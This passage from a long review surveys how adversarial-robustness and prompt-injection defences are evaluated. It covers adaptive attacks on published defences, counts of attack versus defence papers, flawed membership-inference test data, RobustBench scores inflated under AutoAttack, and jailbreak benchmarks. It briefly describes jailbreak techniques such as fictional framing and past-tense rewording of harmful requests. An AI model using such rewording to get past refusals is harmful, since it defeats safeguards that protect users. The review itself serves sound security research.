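Newer results are less uniform. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two small open models. On one model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive ones succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. That is a serious failure, though much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found for the same three defences. The two teams used different models and attacks, so neither result refutes the other. "Adaptive" isn't a fixed standard, so readers still need to know how hard the testers tried.

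*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it held up, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. Because those attacks weren't independent, the attacker's true success rate could be higher than the roughly 0.02% upper bound that independent attacks would give with 95% confidence, and a cleverer attacker might do better. The task was also fairly narrow. The defences had to keep embedded secrets from leaking, and checking a message for a known secret is easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful.

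Some newer defences work outside the model, by checking the actions that an AI agent proposes to take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a procedure for attacking these defences with full knowledge of their rules, and says that nobody yet knows whether they will hold up or fail as earlier ones did.

Some authors still use static testing but are now careful about what they conclude from it. *RAISED* (October 2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection and claims robustness only to fixed attacks. Its authors also tried an adaptive attack, but the attacking program never got enough feedback to improve. They wrote that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and left the question open, though they could have reported the result as a success. Carlini had urged reviewers in 2020 to accept limited claims of this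 kind.

### Incentives, difficulty and cost

Defending a model is hard. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work on large systems. Adversarial training still survives adaptive tests, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and protects only against the kind of change used in training. These difficulties explain why most defences don't work, but not why their authors reported that they did. Either testing must also be hard, or something must discourage authors from testing properly.

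In a 2020 essay, Carlini blames both, along with the shortage of reviewers. A NeurIPS reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper warned that researchers who propose defences "may intentionally or unintentionally neglect strong adaptive attacks".

Adaptive testing spread between 2017 and 2020 without solving much of the problem, so a failure to test doesn't fully explain it. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences in all thirteen papers they examined, using well-known techniques and attacks that were consistently simpler than the ones the authors had tried. By Carlini's count, only three of those papers hadn't tried an adaptive attack, and the other ten overstated their results as well. The authors had the tools but didn't use them well enough. They may have lacked the skill, or they may have stopped when the results looked good, and a finished paper doesn't show which.

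Experts have also published defences that failed. Goodfellow, who helped to invent the fast attack that let researchers do this work with little computation, developed thermometer encoding with three co-authors. David Wagner co-wrote the retests of 2017 and 2018, so he almost certainly knew about adaptive attacks, and he also co-wrote two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, MetaSecAlign and StruQ. This looks like good evidence that testing is hard even for people who know how to do it, although experts want their defences to work as much as anyone else does.

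Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote StruQ with Wagner, was later a main contributor to the paper by Nasr and colleagues that broke it. So researchers do sometimes publish attacks on their own defences, though he did so in a large retest and not in the paper that proposed the defence. Nasr's team included Google DeepMind staff, and it also beat Google's own commercial filter, Model Armor, more than 90% of the time.

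A lack of time and resources for testing is a weak explanation for the image results. Carlini says that he and three colleagues spent two months on the thirteen defences. Even if all four had worked on nothing else, that comes to less than three weeks of one person's time per defence, compared with the six months he imagines an author spending on building one. Less experienced people would need longer, but the time required doesn't look prohibitive. A lack of resources is a better explanation for language models. One standard automated attack sends 512 queries to the model at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a short piece of text. Human attackers usually do better, but few university groups can recruit 500 of them.

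The rewards for retesting are harder to judge. ICML published Athalye and colleagues' paper and NeurIPS accepted Tramèr and colleagues', so the work earns some credit. The NeurIPS reviewers were divided at first but came to agree that the paper had value "although being not perfect", according to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020). Carlini wrote in 2024 that hundreds of people, if not thousands, could break these defences, and that he was amazed not to see dozens racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to the next one at a top security conference. By then he had broken more than 30 published defences, and in *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024) he says he does it because he likes solving puzzles. If the professional rewards for this work were strong, the field would probably depend less on one person who enjoys it.

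In 2020 Carlini listed incentives among the causes of flawed evaluations, but four years later he said he had no idea why they kept appearing, and guessed that people don't realise how hard the problem is. The retests can't show which explanation is right, because they measure how far the scores fell, not why the authors stopped testing. An experiment could help, such as paying some authors to break their own defences before publication and comparing their scores with everyone else's.

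### What a broken defence can teach

Carlini has also argued that a defence can fail and still be worth publishing. His slides for a talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, list the broken defences by conference, with a lesson beside several. Researchers learned from the 2017 defences, for instance, how to choose an attack's objective and when an altered picture that fools one network will fool another. He proposed measuring the field's progress by what researchers learn rather than by how much robustness improves.

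Failed defences have sometimes pointed to better ones. Carlini and Wagner broke a detector that ran the network many times with random parts switched off, but on CIFAR10 this took image changes about five times larger than usual, which were still too small to see. They called randomness the most promising direction for future work. Tramèr and colleagues say that the ideas behind the thirteen defences they tested may have some merit, even though the original evaluations were inadequate.

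The argument is weaker when defences keep failing for the same reason. The slides list obfuscated gradients for 2018 and a row of question marks for 2019. A year later, Carlini reported that the thirteen defences had failed in basically the same way as their predecessors, and that there was no deep new lesson. Several of them had the known flaw despite long arguments in their papers that they did not.

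People probably learn most from a retest when they use it to build the next defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) broke a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a language model's internal activity, then rebuilt it. The paper used earlier failures of similar defences to decide how demanding its test of the new version should be, and ran its own adaptive attack on that version.

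## Why attack papers outnumber defence papers

Few researchers retest other people's defences, but many papers present attacks on models. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper and argues that the field rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them.

### How Zhang counted the papers

Zhang labelled the works cited in 16 SoK ("systematization of knowledge") papers, which each survey and organise an area of security research. Zhang classed a paper as an attack if its main contribution was a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it mainly prevented, detected or reduced such attacks, or certified that a model could withstand them. Surveys, datasets and papers with no clear main contribution went into a third group, which Zhang excluded from the analysis. Zhang based the labels on each work's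 title and the SoK's description of it, with the abstract as a fallback, and does not report checking whether a second reader would assign the same labels.

With duplicates removed, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. Most of the difference came from security venues, which published 189 attacks and 90 defences, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. AI venues published 332 attacks and 297 defences, or 1.12 to 1. Attacks outnumbered defences at all four major security conferences, with the highest ratio at USENIX Security (3.50 to 1). Defences outnumbered attacks at four leading AI conferences, with 0.71 attacks per defence at AAAI, 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. Computer vision conferences, which also count as AI venues here, published many more attacks than defences.

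These figures cover only papers cited in SoKs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) surveyed more than 400 papers from six leading vision and machine learning venues over three years. About 74% of the papers at machine learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at vision venues. Even if all the others were attack papers, there would be only 0.35 attack papers per defence paper in machine learning and 1.5 in vision. The direction agrees with Zhang's results, but machine learning conferences favour defences far more strongly in this count. The surplus of attack papers is mostly in security and vision research.

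Zhang also looked at 21 ordinary surveys and reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence, but averaging ratios exaggerates the lead. If one survey cites five attacks per defence and another cites five defences per attack, the two ratios average 2.6, although the imbalances cancel out. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys behind the average gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1. An earlier count in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was similar, with 54% of the papers reviewed covering only attacks, 35% only defences and 11% both.

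### What each side has to prove

Zhang's main explanation is the asymmetry already familiar from the retests: an attack needs one success, while a defence has to hold against everything. Let f be a model, x an input with the correct label y, and S the set of changes that the threat model allows. The two claims are then

$$\text{Attack: } \exists\,\delta\in S:\ f(x+\delta)\neq y \qquad\quad \text{Defence: } \forall\,\delta\in S:\ f(x+\delta)=y$$

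An attacker can prove their claim with a single altered picture. A defender's claim covers every allowed change, even though most defenders claim only high, rather than perfect, robust accuracy.

This asymmetry is older than neural network research. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe a system failing but can never observe that it is secure. He had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't show the password is safe, since somebody may guess it tomorrow, but it also doesn't refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess it, because waiting can't disprove a prediction with no deadline. Attack papers benefit from this too, because other researchers can check whether an attack worked in the experiment but can't disprove a suggestion that criminals will one day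 use it.

Attackers can also produce novel work more easily, according to Zhang, because each new model or interface is another target for a known technique. A defender has to show that a method works across several models and datasets without making the system slow or inaccurate. Fixing a problem can also cost much more than demonstrating it. For example, researchers can extract a neural network from a chip by measuring physical signals with off-the-shelf equipment, while an effective defence may require new hardware.

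Jailbreak research is an example of novelty that takes little effort. The essay *do not write jailbreak papers*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that many papers take a known attack, such as wrapping a harmful request in a fictional scene, and change it enough to raise the success rate by perhaps 5%. It adds that researchers testing defences still use the original version of one well-known automated attack rather than its marginally better successors. The essay also includes a colleague's objection that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough.

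The logical argument is sound, but it can't explain the venue figures by itself. A defence is just as hard to prove at NeurIPS as at USENIX Security, yet defence papers outnumber attack papers at NeurIPS and the reverse is true at USENIX Security. Zhang attributes this partly to the norms of different research communities, which is plausible. A count of published papers can't show whether reviewers at security conferences prefer attack papers or receive more of them. Researchers could test this by including rejected papers in the count, or by comparing the scores reviewers give to attack and defence papers of similar quality.

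The technical difficulties that Rando and colleagues describe for language models are a rival explanation, because they would limit the number of good defences whatever the rewards. Zhang's claim that defences face a stricter standard also fits poorly with the impossible scores that Carlini found in defences accepted by a top security conference.

### How the choice of surveys changes the ratio

In Zhang's table of individual SoKs, 12 of the 16 cite more attacks than defences (the text says 11). Together, the 16 SoKs cite 787 attacks and 563 defences before duplicates are removed, a ratio of 1.40. Two SoKs strongly influence these totals. One, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, and the other, on certified robustness, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences.

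| SoKs included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16, duplicates left in | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without either of these | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| Without black-box attacks and physical side channels | 545 | 542 | 1.01 |

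Attacks stay ahead if any single SoK is removed, so the lead doesn't depend on one outlier. Its size does depend on which topics researchers happened to survey. Without the SoKs on black-box attacks and physical side channels, the count would have been almost exactly even. A second survey of certified robustness could have put defences ahead.

A survey's topic also largely determines what it cites. Zhang notes that the most attack-heavy SoKs are each about one kind of attack, and that the defence-heavy ones tend to be about a defensive method. The 162 defences in the certified-robustness SoK fit the argument about proof, since certification is the one area where a defender can prove the universal claim. But a survey of that subject would list mostly defences anyway.

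The ratio of attack to defence papers also depends on how they are labelled. One SoK covers tools that help people evade facial recognition. Zhang counts these as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but someone who uses such a tool to avoid being tracked would probably call it a defence. Swapping the attack and defence labels for that SoK alone would reduce the overall ratio from 1.40 to 1.26.

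Zhang acknowledges that the figures describe how surveys represent the field and not its total output, and suggests a larger study using DBLP, a database of computer science publications. In these surveys, attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. The later narrowing may not be real, because surveys take time to write and publish and so cite few recent papers.

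### Attacks tested under favourable conditions

Zhang also argues that attack papers often make threats look worse than they are. For example, some attacks reconstruct private training data from the updates that participants in a shared training project send one another. These attacks often work best when each update comes from a single training example, because reconstruction is much harder when many examples are mixed together.

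The best-documented case is the membership inference attack, which is meant to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers use these attacks to study privacy leaks and to look for copyrighted books in training data. A proper test requires choosing texts at random, training a model on half of them and checking whether the attack can distinguish the two halves. Training a large language model costs too much for most groups. Many instead compared older texts that an existing model was probably trained on, such as Wikipedia articles, with texts published after its training data ended.

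In *SoK*, a survey of these attacks that appeared at a 2025 security conference, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) identified at least 10 new attacks that researchers had tested on data of this kind. But old and new texts differ in ways unrelated to the model. Meeus and colleagues built a simple classifier that counted the words in each text without using the language model. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

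On WikiMIA, a popular test set of Wikipedia excerpts, the word counter scored 0.99. The attack introduced with that dataset had scored 0.74 against one model, even though it could query the model. The most useful words in WikiMIA were mainly years, such as 2014 and 2023, so the word counter could sort the excerpts by the dates they mentioned. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, the word counter scored 0.94 and the attack scored 0.88.

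Careful researchers also made this mistake. Meeus had co-written one of the two papers that introduced this way of collecting test data, and his team had tried to prevent the problem by matching old books by original publication date. The word counter could still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because the website that supplied the books had changed its standard opening and closing text. It still scored 0.89 after the first and last tenth of each book were removed.

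Meeus and colleagues then ran 11 versions of the attacks on texts that a model's developers had randomly divided into training and test sets. Across six kinds of text, every score fell between 0.47 and 0.54, about what guessing would give. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), published the same week, independently found that methods with no access to the model could beat the attacks, and warned against relying on the attacks to detect copyright violations.

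The low scores may have causes besides poor attacks. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that a text leaves little trace when it appears once in an enormous training set, and that training texts and outside texts often share many phrases. Meeus and colleagues planted artificial passages in a model's training data and found that the best attack scored 0.70 when a passage appeared 1,000 times and 0.54 when it appeared 10 times.

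The cost of training explains why researchers avoided a randomised experiment, but not why they skipped the word-counting check, which needs no language model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* had warned about mismatched test data in February 2024, and Meeus and colleagues found a new attack tested on such data as late as September. The attack's developers may have wanted to compare their results with earlier papers, or they may not have known about the problem. Nobody has tested whether the rewards for publishing a new attack led researchers to skip the check.

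Researchers had also used the flawed data to judge defences, including methods for making a model forget part of its training data. If an attack can't detect whether a model has seen a text, its failure after the "forgetting" is little evidence that the method worked. Newer tests are designed to correct the mismatch. *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), a benchmark, compares 15 attacks on four open language models. It matches seen and unseen texts for date, quality and vocabulary, and includes an unmatched version to measure how much the mismatch affects the results.

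### Whether the field needs more defences

Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers, and considers two objections to the call for more work on defence. One is that researchers have to study the attacks first, because a defence against a poorly understood threat may be useless or misleading. Carlini similarly argues that nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. He and his co-authors showed that an attacker could spend under $100 on expired web domains that had hosted pictures in public training datasets, and replace the pictures with malicious ones. They told the datasets' maintainers, who added checks for altered files before the attack became public. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues more generally that security improves when each newly found flaw guides the next repair.

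Zhang accepts this for new areas, but replies that researchers have already spent years mapping adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction (copying a model by querying it or studying the device it runs on). If early exploration explained the surplus of attacks, Zhang argues, the surplus should have shrunk as the field matured, but it grew. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the growth figures come from the same 16 SoKs and researchers kept moving to new systems, so some of the mapping had to start again. Membership inference is also a poor example of a well-mapped threat, because many of its results for language models turned out to be unreliable. That area probably needed better attack research before more defences.

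The other objection is that good defences already exist but are hard to get into products. They may slow a system down, reduce its accuracy or need changes to hardware, and another paper won't solve these problems. Some companies may also use defences they never publish. Zhang concedes that the objection may be right in some areas, and widens the proposal to include engineering for deployment, secure hardware and the upkeep of benchmarks. But other people can't learn what works from private fixes, so Zhang still wants stronger incentives for public research on defence, but leaves open what they should be.

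## How benchmarks and leaderboards set the agenda

One clear incentive for people who build defences is a place near the top of a public ranking. A benchmark is a shared dataset with an agreed way to score models on it, and a leaderboard lists the models in order of score. Once a field has both, a research group can look up the top score, beat it and report the improvement as its contribution. Reviewers can check that claim quickly, but deciding whether the problem was worth working on takes judgement and invites argument.

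*MeanSparse* (2024) is a good example. Its authors took the CIFAR-10 classifier at the top of a leaderboard called RobustBench and, without retraining it, added a step that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Setting this up took one pass over the training pictures. They reported that robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, "setting a new record". (The record didn't last.)

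### What RobustBench fixes

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard at a time when there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and it was often unclear which defences worked. The leaderboard fixes several choices that researchers would otherwise make when testing their own defences. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs. The budget for changing each pixel value is 8/255 for the CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet. Separate rankings cover changes limited by straight-line distance and ordinary damage to pictures, such as blur.

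The attack is also the same for everyone. AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced, combines four attacks and leaves the tester no settings to choose, and so none to choose badly. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. Another looks for the smallest change that works, and the last is a black-box attack. A model gets credit for a picture only if all four attacks fail:

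$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in\{1,2,3,4\}} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{a})=y_i\big]$$

Here N is the number of test pictures and δᵢᵃ is the change that attack a finds for picture i. The term in brackets is 1 if the model f still gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't, so the minimum for a picture is 0 if any attack succeeds.

To enter, a team needs a public paper and must share its trained model, which the maintainers then test themselves. They don't accept models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, that have a random component, or that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture, because standard attacks often fail against such models even when they aren't robust. Croce and colleagues accepted that these rules might bias the leaderboard and promised to relax them if somebody found a reliable standard test. Until then,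 a group with a randomised defence can't get a rank, although in 2017 Carlini and Wagner had called randomness the most promising direction. The rule may have discouraged some people from studying such defences, but that is a guess.

### From 44% to 74%

In April 2026, RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table listed 98 defended models. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 ranked 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best score had reached 65.87% by late 2020. Adding another eight points took nearly four years, and the model that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024 still ranks first, with 73.71%.

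Many of the later gains came with more training data. All top ten entries involve a model trained on at least 20 million synthetic pictures. The leading model used 300 million, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's own training set. RobustBench's column for extra training data doesn't count synthetic pictures, though a note under the paper's title mentions them. Training the leading model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance by scaling up the same methods would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The difficulty of the problem and the amount of computation required could therefore explain much of the slowdown, even if incentives played no part.

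New entries to the ranking have also become less common. By the dates in the table, 48 of the 98 entries come from 2020 or 2021, 17 from 2022, 4 from 2023, 10 from 2024 and none from 2025 or 2026. Researchers may have moved to language models, they may no longer be able to afford a competitive entry, or the maintainers may have stopped adding new ones.

The entries also resemble one another. In 74 of the 98, the model is or includes some form of WideResNet, a network design from 2016. Bartoldson and colleagues knew that a modified version had scored slightly higher than the ordinary one, but they kept the ordinary version because it was widely used for this problem, which makes their result easier to compare with earlier ones. Researchers rarely say in print, as they did, that a convention determined what they built.

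### What the common test corrected

The best argument for the leaderboard is that earlier evidence of robustness was unreliable. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost every model. Four defences near the bottom of RobustBench's table, two of which had appeared at leading conferences, have robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%.

Earlier attempts at a shared record depended on volunteers. Croce and colleagues describe RobustML, a website that collected claims about defences and invited other people to submit attacks on them, but people rarely did. An automatic test takes much less work, because anyone can run AutoAttack in a few lines of code and a reviewer can ask for the result without knowing how to design an attack.

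The maintainers also look for signs that the test has failed. AutoAttack gives a warning if its black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. This pattern had already been seen with thermometer encoding. The leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy any attack has produced, and the maintainers invite outsiders to submit better attacks.

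The leaderboard tests every entry on the same 10,000 pictures, so models might improve by fitting quirks of that collection. Under AutoAttack, the fourth-place model classifies only 38 more pictures correctly than the fifth. But Croce and colleagues found that the early models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to do better on similar pictures from other collections, with and without an attacker. This suggests that most of the early progress was real, at least for small photographs and small changes to them.

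### Records that disappeared

There is better evidence that some models do well against AutoAttack in particular. For four of the 98 entries, a different attack brought accuracy more than one point below the AutoAttack score. One is k-Winners Take All, which also appeared in the retests. In the other three, researchers added a component to a model already on the leaderboard. Two of these used MeanSparse, and the third, from 2021, used a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE), which treats part of the network's calculation as a continuous process. The table compares the robust accuracy of the original and altered models.

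| Added component | Original model | Altered model, AutoAttack | Altered model, best later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 entry | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE, on a 2021 entry | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three additions appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but further testing showed that each model was less robust than the one it started from. The testers used existing techniques against two of them. Against MeanSparse, they replaced the new step with a smooth approximation when they calculated gradients. Against the neural ODE, they altered pictures to fool the original model and reused them on the new one.

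Four out of 98 is a low rate, but the true rate could be higher, because the table lists no result from a stronger attack for most entries, and perhaps nobody has tried one. The rate also doesn't show that anyone set out to game the ranking. An author who runs AutoAttack has done what the leaderboard requires, and may see little reason to keep looking for an attack that would lower the score. So the common test probably raised the minimum standard of evaluation, but also gave authors an acceptable reason to stop looking for stronger attacks.

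Corrections also spread slowly. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still called the MeanSparse model the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, because its comparison used only AutoAttack scores.

### What the ranking leaves out

Bunzel mainly wanted to know how much accuracy on ordinary pictures a model loses when it is made robust. Papers usually report a defended model's accuracy with and without an attack, but not how well a normal network would have done. A company that reads "84%" can't tell whether it would lose two points of accuracy or ten. Bunzel compared the 98 models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points, with losses of 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a similar design because no figure was available for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 fell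 to 14 points, and the other two figures hardly changed.

The best robust models on CIFAR-10 now lose much less accuracy on unaltered pictures. The last entry in RobustBench's table, an ordinary network, gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and none under attack. The leading entry gets 93.68% of unaltered pictures right, but it is a far larger network trained on 300 million extra pictures, and the table has no column for computing power, memory or speed.

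Ranking by one number also hides trade-offs that matter to users. The sixth-ranked entry, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, makes about a quarter fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures than the leader, but its robust accuracy is four points lower. A firm that rarely faces attackers would probably prefer it. The ranking doesn't show how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy either. Croce and colleagues found an average mismatch of 21% for the robust models they examined, compared with 4% for an ordinary one, mostly because the robust models were underconfident. A simple adjustment after training removed much of the difference.

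The choice of datasets is also narrow. Croce and colleagues counted the entries in their rankings for deliberate attacks and found that 81 of 101 (80%) were for CIFAR-10. In Bunzel's later count, the share had fallen to 63% (118 of 186), partly because ImageNet entries rose from 6 to 30. Even so, 84% of the later entries were for one of the two CIFAR collections of small images. These counts cover one leaderboard, not the whole literature. Researchers who study shifts in data have separate benchmarks, such as WILDS and DomainBed.

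Technical difficulty again explains part of this, since training a robust model on large photographs takes more computation, but popularity also played a role. Croce and colleagues began with the kinds of attack that researchers studied most, and planned to add others once they became "widely accepted in the community". That rule is sensible for maintainers with limited time, but it means a problem has to be popular before it gets a ranking, and the ranking then makes the problem easier to publish on. Croce and colleagues also warned that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

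### Benchmarks for language models

Researchers have tried to build the same kind of common test for chatbots. HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether a model can resist attempts to make it produce harmful answers, and AgentDojo tests attacks and defences for AI agents. All three date from 2024. Five of the eight people who wrote the RobustBench paper also worked on JailbreakBench.

A benchmark for language models becomes outdated sooner if it uses a fixed list of attack prompts. RobustBench's pictures never change, but AutoAttack computes new changes to them for each model. A stored prompt is the attack itself, so once it is public, companies can train their models to refuse it or add a filter that blocks it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 attack that worked on the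 largest commercial models. Some of them soon resisted it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they had become more robust or had been trained to block that particular attack. People later found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading models. A list of older prompts wouldn't have revealed this weakness, and the 2025 retest of twelve defences used adaptive attacks for the same reason.

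Automatic judges can distort a ranking even when the attacks are new. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful replies and the benchmark's judge detects 80 of them. One defence filters replies with a copy of the same judge. It blocks those 80, the judge misses the other 20, and the measured attack success rate is zero. Another defence uses an unrelated filter that blocks 90 of the 100. The judge detects perhaps eight of the remaining ten, so the measured rate is 8%. The second defence gets the worse score even though it lets through half as many harmful replies. Rando and colleagues describe the general problem and add that a strong attack may be scored as a failure because it causes the judge to err along with the model.

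Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which judges of this kind were often only slightly better than random guessing. They also object to combining different problems in one score. HarmBench, for example, treats reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a low score may reflect a design decision rather than a weakness under attack. They also cite studies of machine learning in general that found incomplete reporting, improvements too small to be statistically significant, and test data leaking into training. Those studies aren't about robustness in particular, but robustness research can have the same faults.

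### A simpler test for chatbots

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to split the problem into parts they can measure. One benchmark might test only whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs, because a program can detect a slur far more easily than it can judge harm. Another might use a model trained to keep a key secret unless it receives a hidden trigger phrase. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, and could measure how close each method comes to finding it.

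They also call for community leaderboards with shared code, and ask reviewers to discourage attacks without an open implementation. For closed models, they suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for guaranteed periods, so two groups can test the same system. Some version of this seems necessary, because companies update closed models without notice.

Schwinn and colleagues propose more leaderboards, although they blame much of the past decade's lack of progress on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers. They defend the proposal by arguing that the evaluations behind those numbers were weak and the criteria unclear. RobustBench partly supports them, since a common test exposed defences that barely worked, but it also gave researchers a score they could raise without making a model more robust. Schwinn and colleagues also say that academics are freer than companies to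 test systems rigorously. Academics are freer from commercial pressure, but not from pressure to publish record scores.

Schwinn and colleagues take seriously the objection that simple tests could widen the gap between research and real attacks. An attacker usually faces filters and monitoring as well as a model, and a defence that protects a secret key may do nothing against a polite request for something dangerous. They therefore present the simple benchmarks as an addition to realistic testing, and promise to review their arguments after a year or more.

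They also predicted that few people would retest defences for language models, because computing costs are high and many researchers lack the resources or the incentive. Nasr and colleagues' well-resourced retest came later that year, but the prediction may still hold for most university groups. A leaderboard would help those groups only if somebody else paid to run the attacks.

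## Changing data: published methods and what production teams do

Papers on distribution shift are usually about how to train a model once so that it keeps working on data from a new source. Companies that run models in production more often expect the data to change, so they monitor for change and retrain the model.

### A classifier changes hospitals

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find tumours in images of tissue, and the classifier is right 95% of the time there. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Nine in ten of the images are routine, and it gets 97% of those right. The rest come from complicated cases, and it gets only 77% of those right:

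$$0.9\times 97\% + 0.1\times 77\% = 95\%$$

At a second hospital, half the images come from complicated cases. The classifier is no less accurate on either kind of image, but its overall accuracy falls to 87%. The second hospital's scanner also produces slightly different colours, which lowers accuracy on both kinds by another eight points, to 79% overall. The same software now makes 210 mistakes in 1,000 images instead of 50.

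Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe such changes by treating the data as a mixture:

$$P = \sum_{d} q_d\,P_d$$

Here P_d is the distribution of data from one domain, such as a hospital or a camera, and q_d is that domain's share of the total. In subpopulation shift, the shares change among domains that were in the training data, as with the complicated cases. In domain generalization, the model must handle data from a domain whose share was zero during training, as with the new scanner.

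### Training once for somewhere new

In most academic work on domain generalization, researchers take labelled data from several domains, train a model on all but one and test it on the one left out. In PACS, a popular dataset, the domains include photos and cartoons, so a model might have to recognise a cartoon dog after training on other kinds of picture.

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for this problem, which researchers had tested on different datasets with different rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training, which pools the data from all the domains and minimises the average error, on a common test of seven image datasets called DomainBed. Each method got 20 random attempts at finding good settings, and the researchers repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary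 training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best method, CORAL, which trains the network to produce statistically similar features for every domain, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under either of the two other ways of choosing settings that they tried.

On four datasets, ordinary training also beat the best results in earlier papers, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought this was probably due to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and added that some of the rival methods might improve with the same treatment. This therefore doesn't prove that the methods were useless, but some of the apparent progress may have come from comparing them with a badly tuned baseline.

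They also found that some papers didn't explain how the researchers chose their settings. This matters because a researcher who tunes a model on the hidden domain is using test data to improve its score. On a set of coloured digits, a method called invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% when they tuned it on the training domains and 70.2% when they tuned it on the hidden one.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of the tasks were realistic. They pointed out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect some and label them.

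To make the problem more realistic, Koh and colleagues worked with specialists to assemble ten datasets with shifts from real applications, including tissue slides from five hospitals and wildlife photos from 323 cameras. One model that identified land use from satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa. Models did substantially worse outside their training data on all ten datasets, and existing methods for handling shift didn't close the gap.

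However, Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which the shift clearly lowered accuracy. An appendix lists several they left out because it didn't, such as driving scenes from different places. That is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it means WILDS can't show how often real shifts lower accuracy.

### The same test in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training is still hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls this a "persistent puzzle" and cites a 2025 study in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training outscored all the recent leading methods on DomainBed. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ordinary training and CORAL on two of the datasets and compared the results with earlier benchmark scores.

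| Dataset | Run | Ordinary training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | Earlier benchmark | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 2026 rerun | 67.1% | 67.3% |
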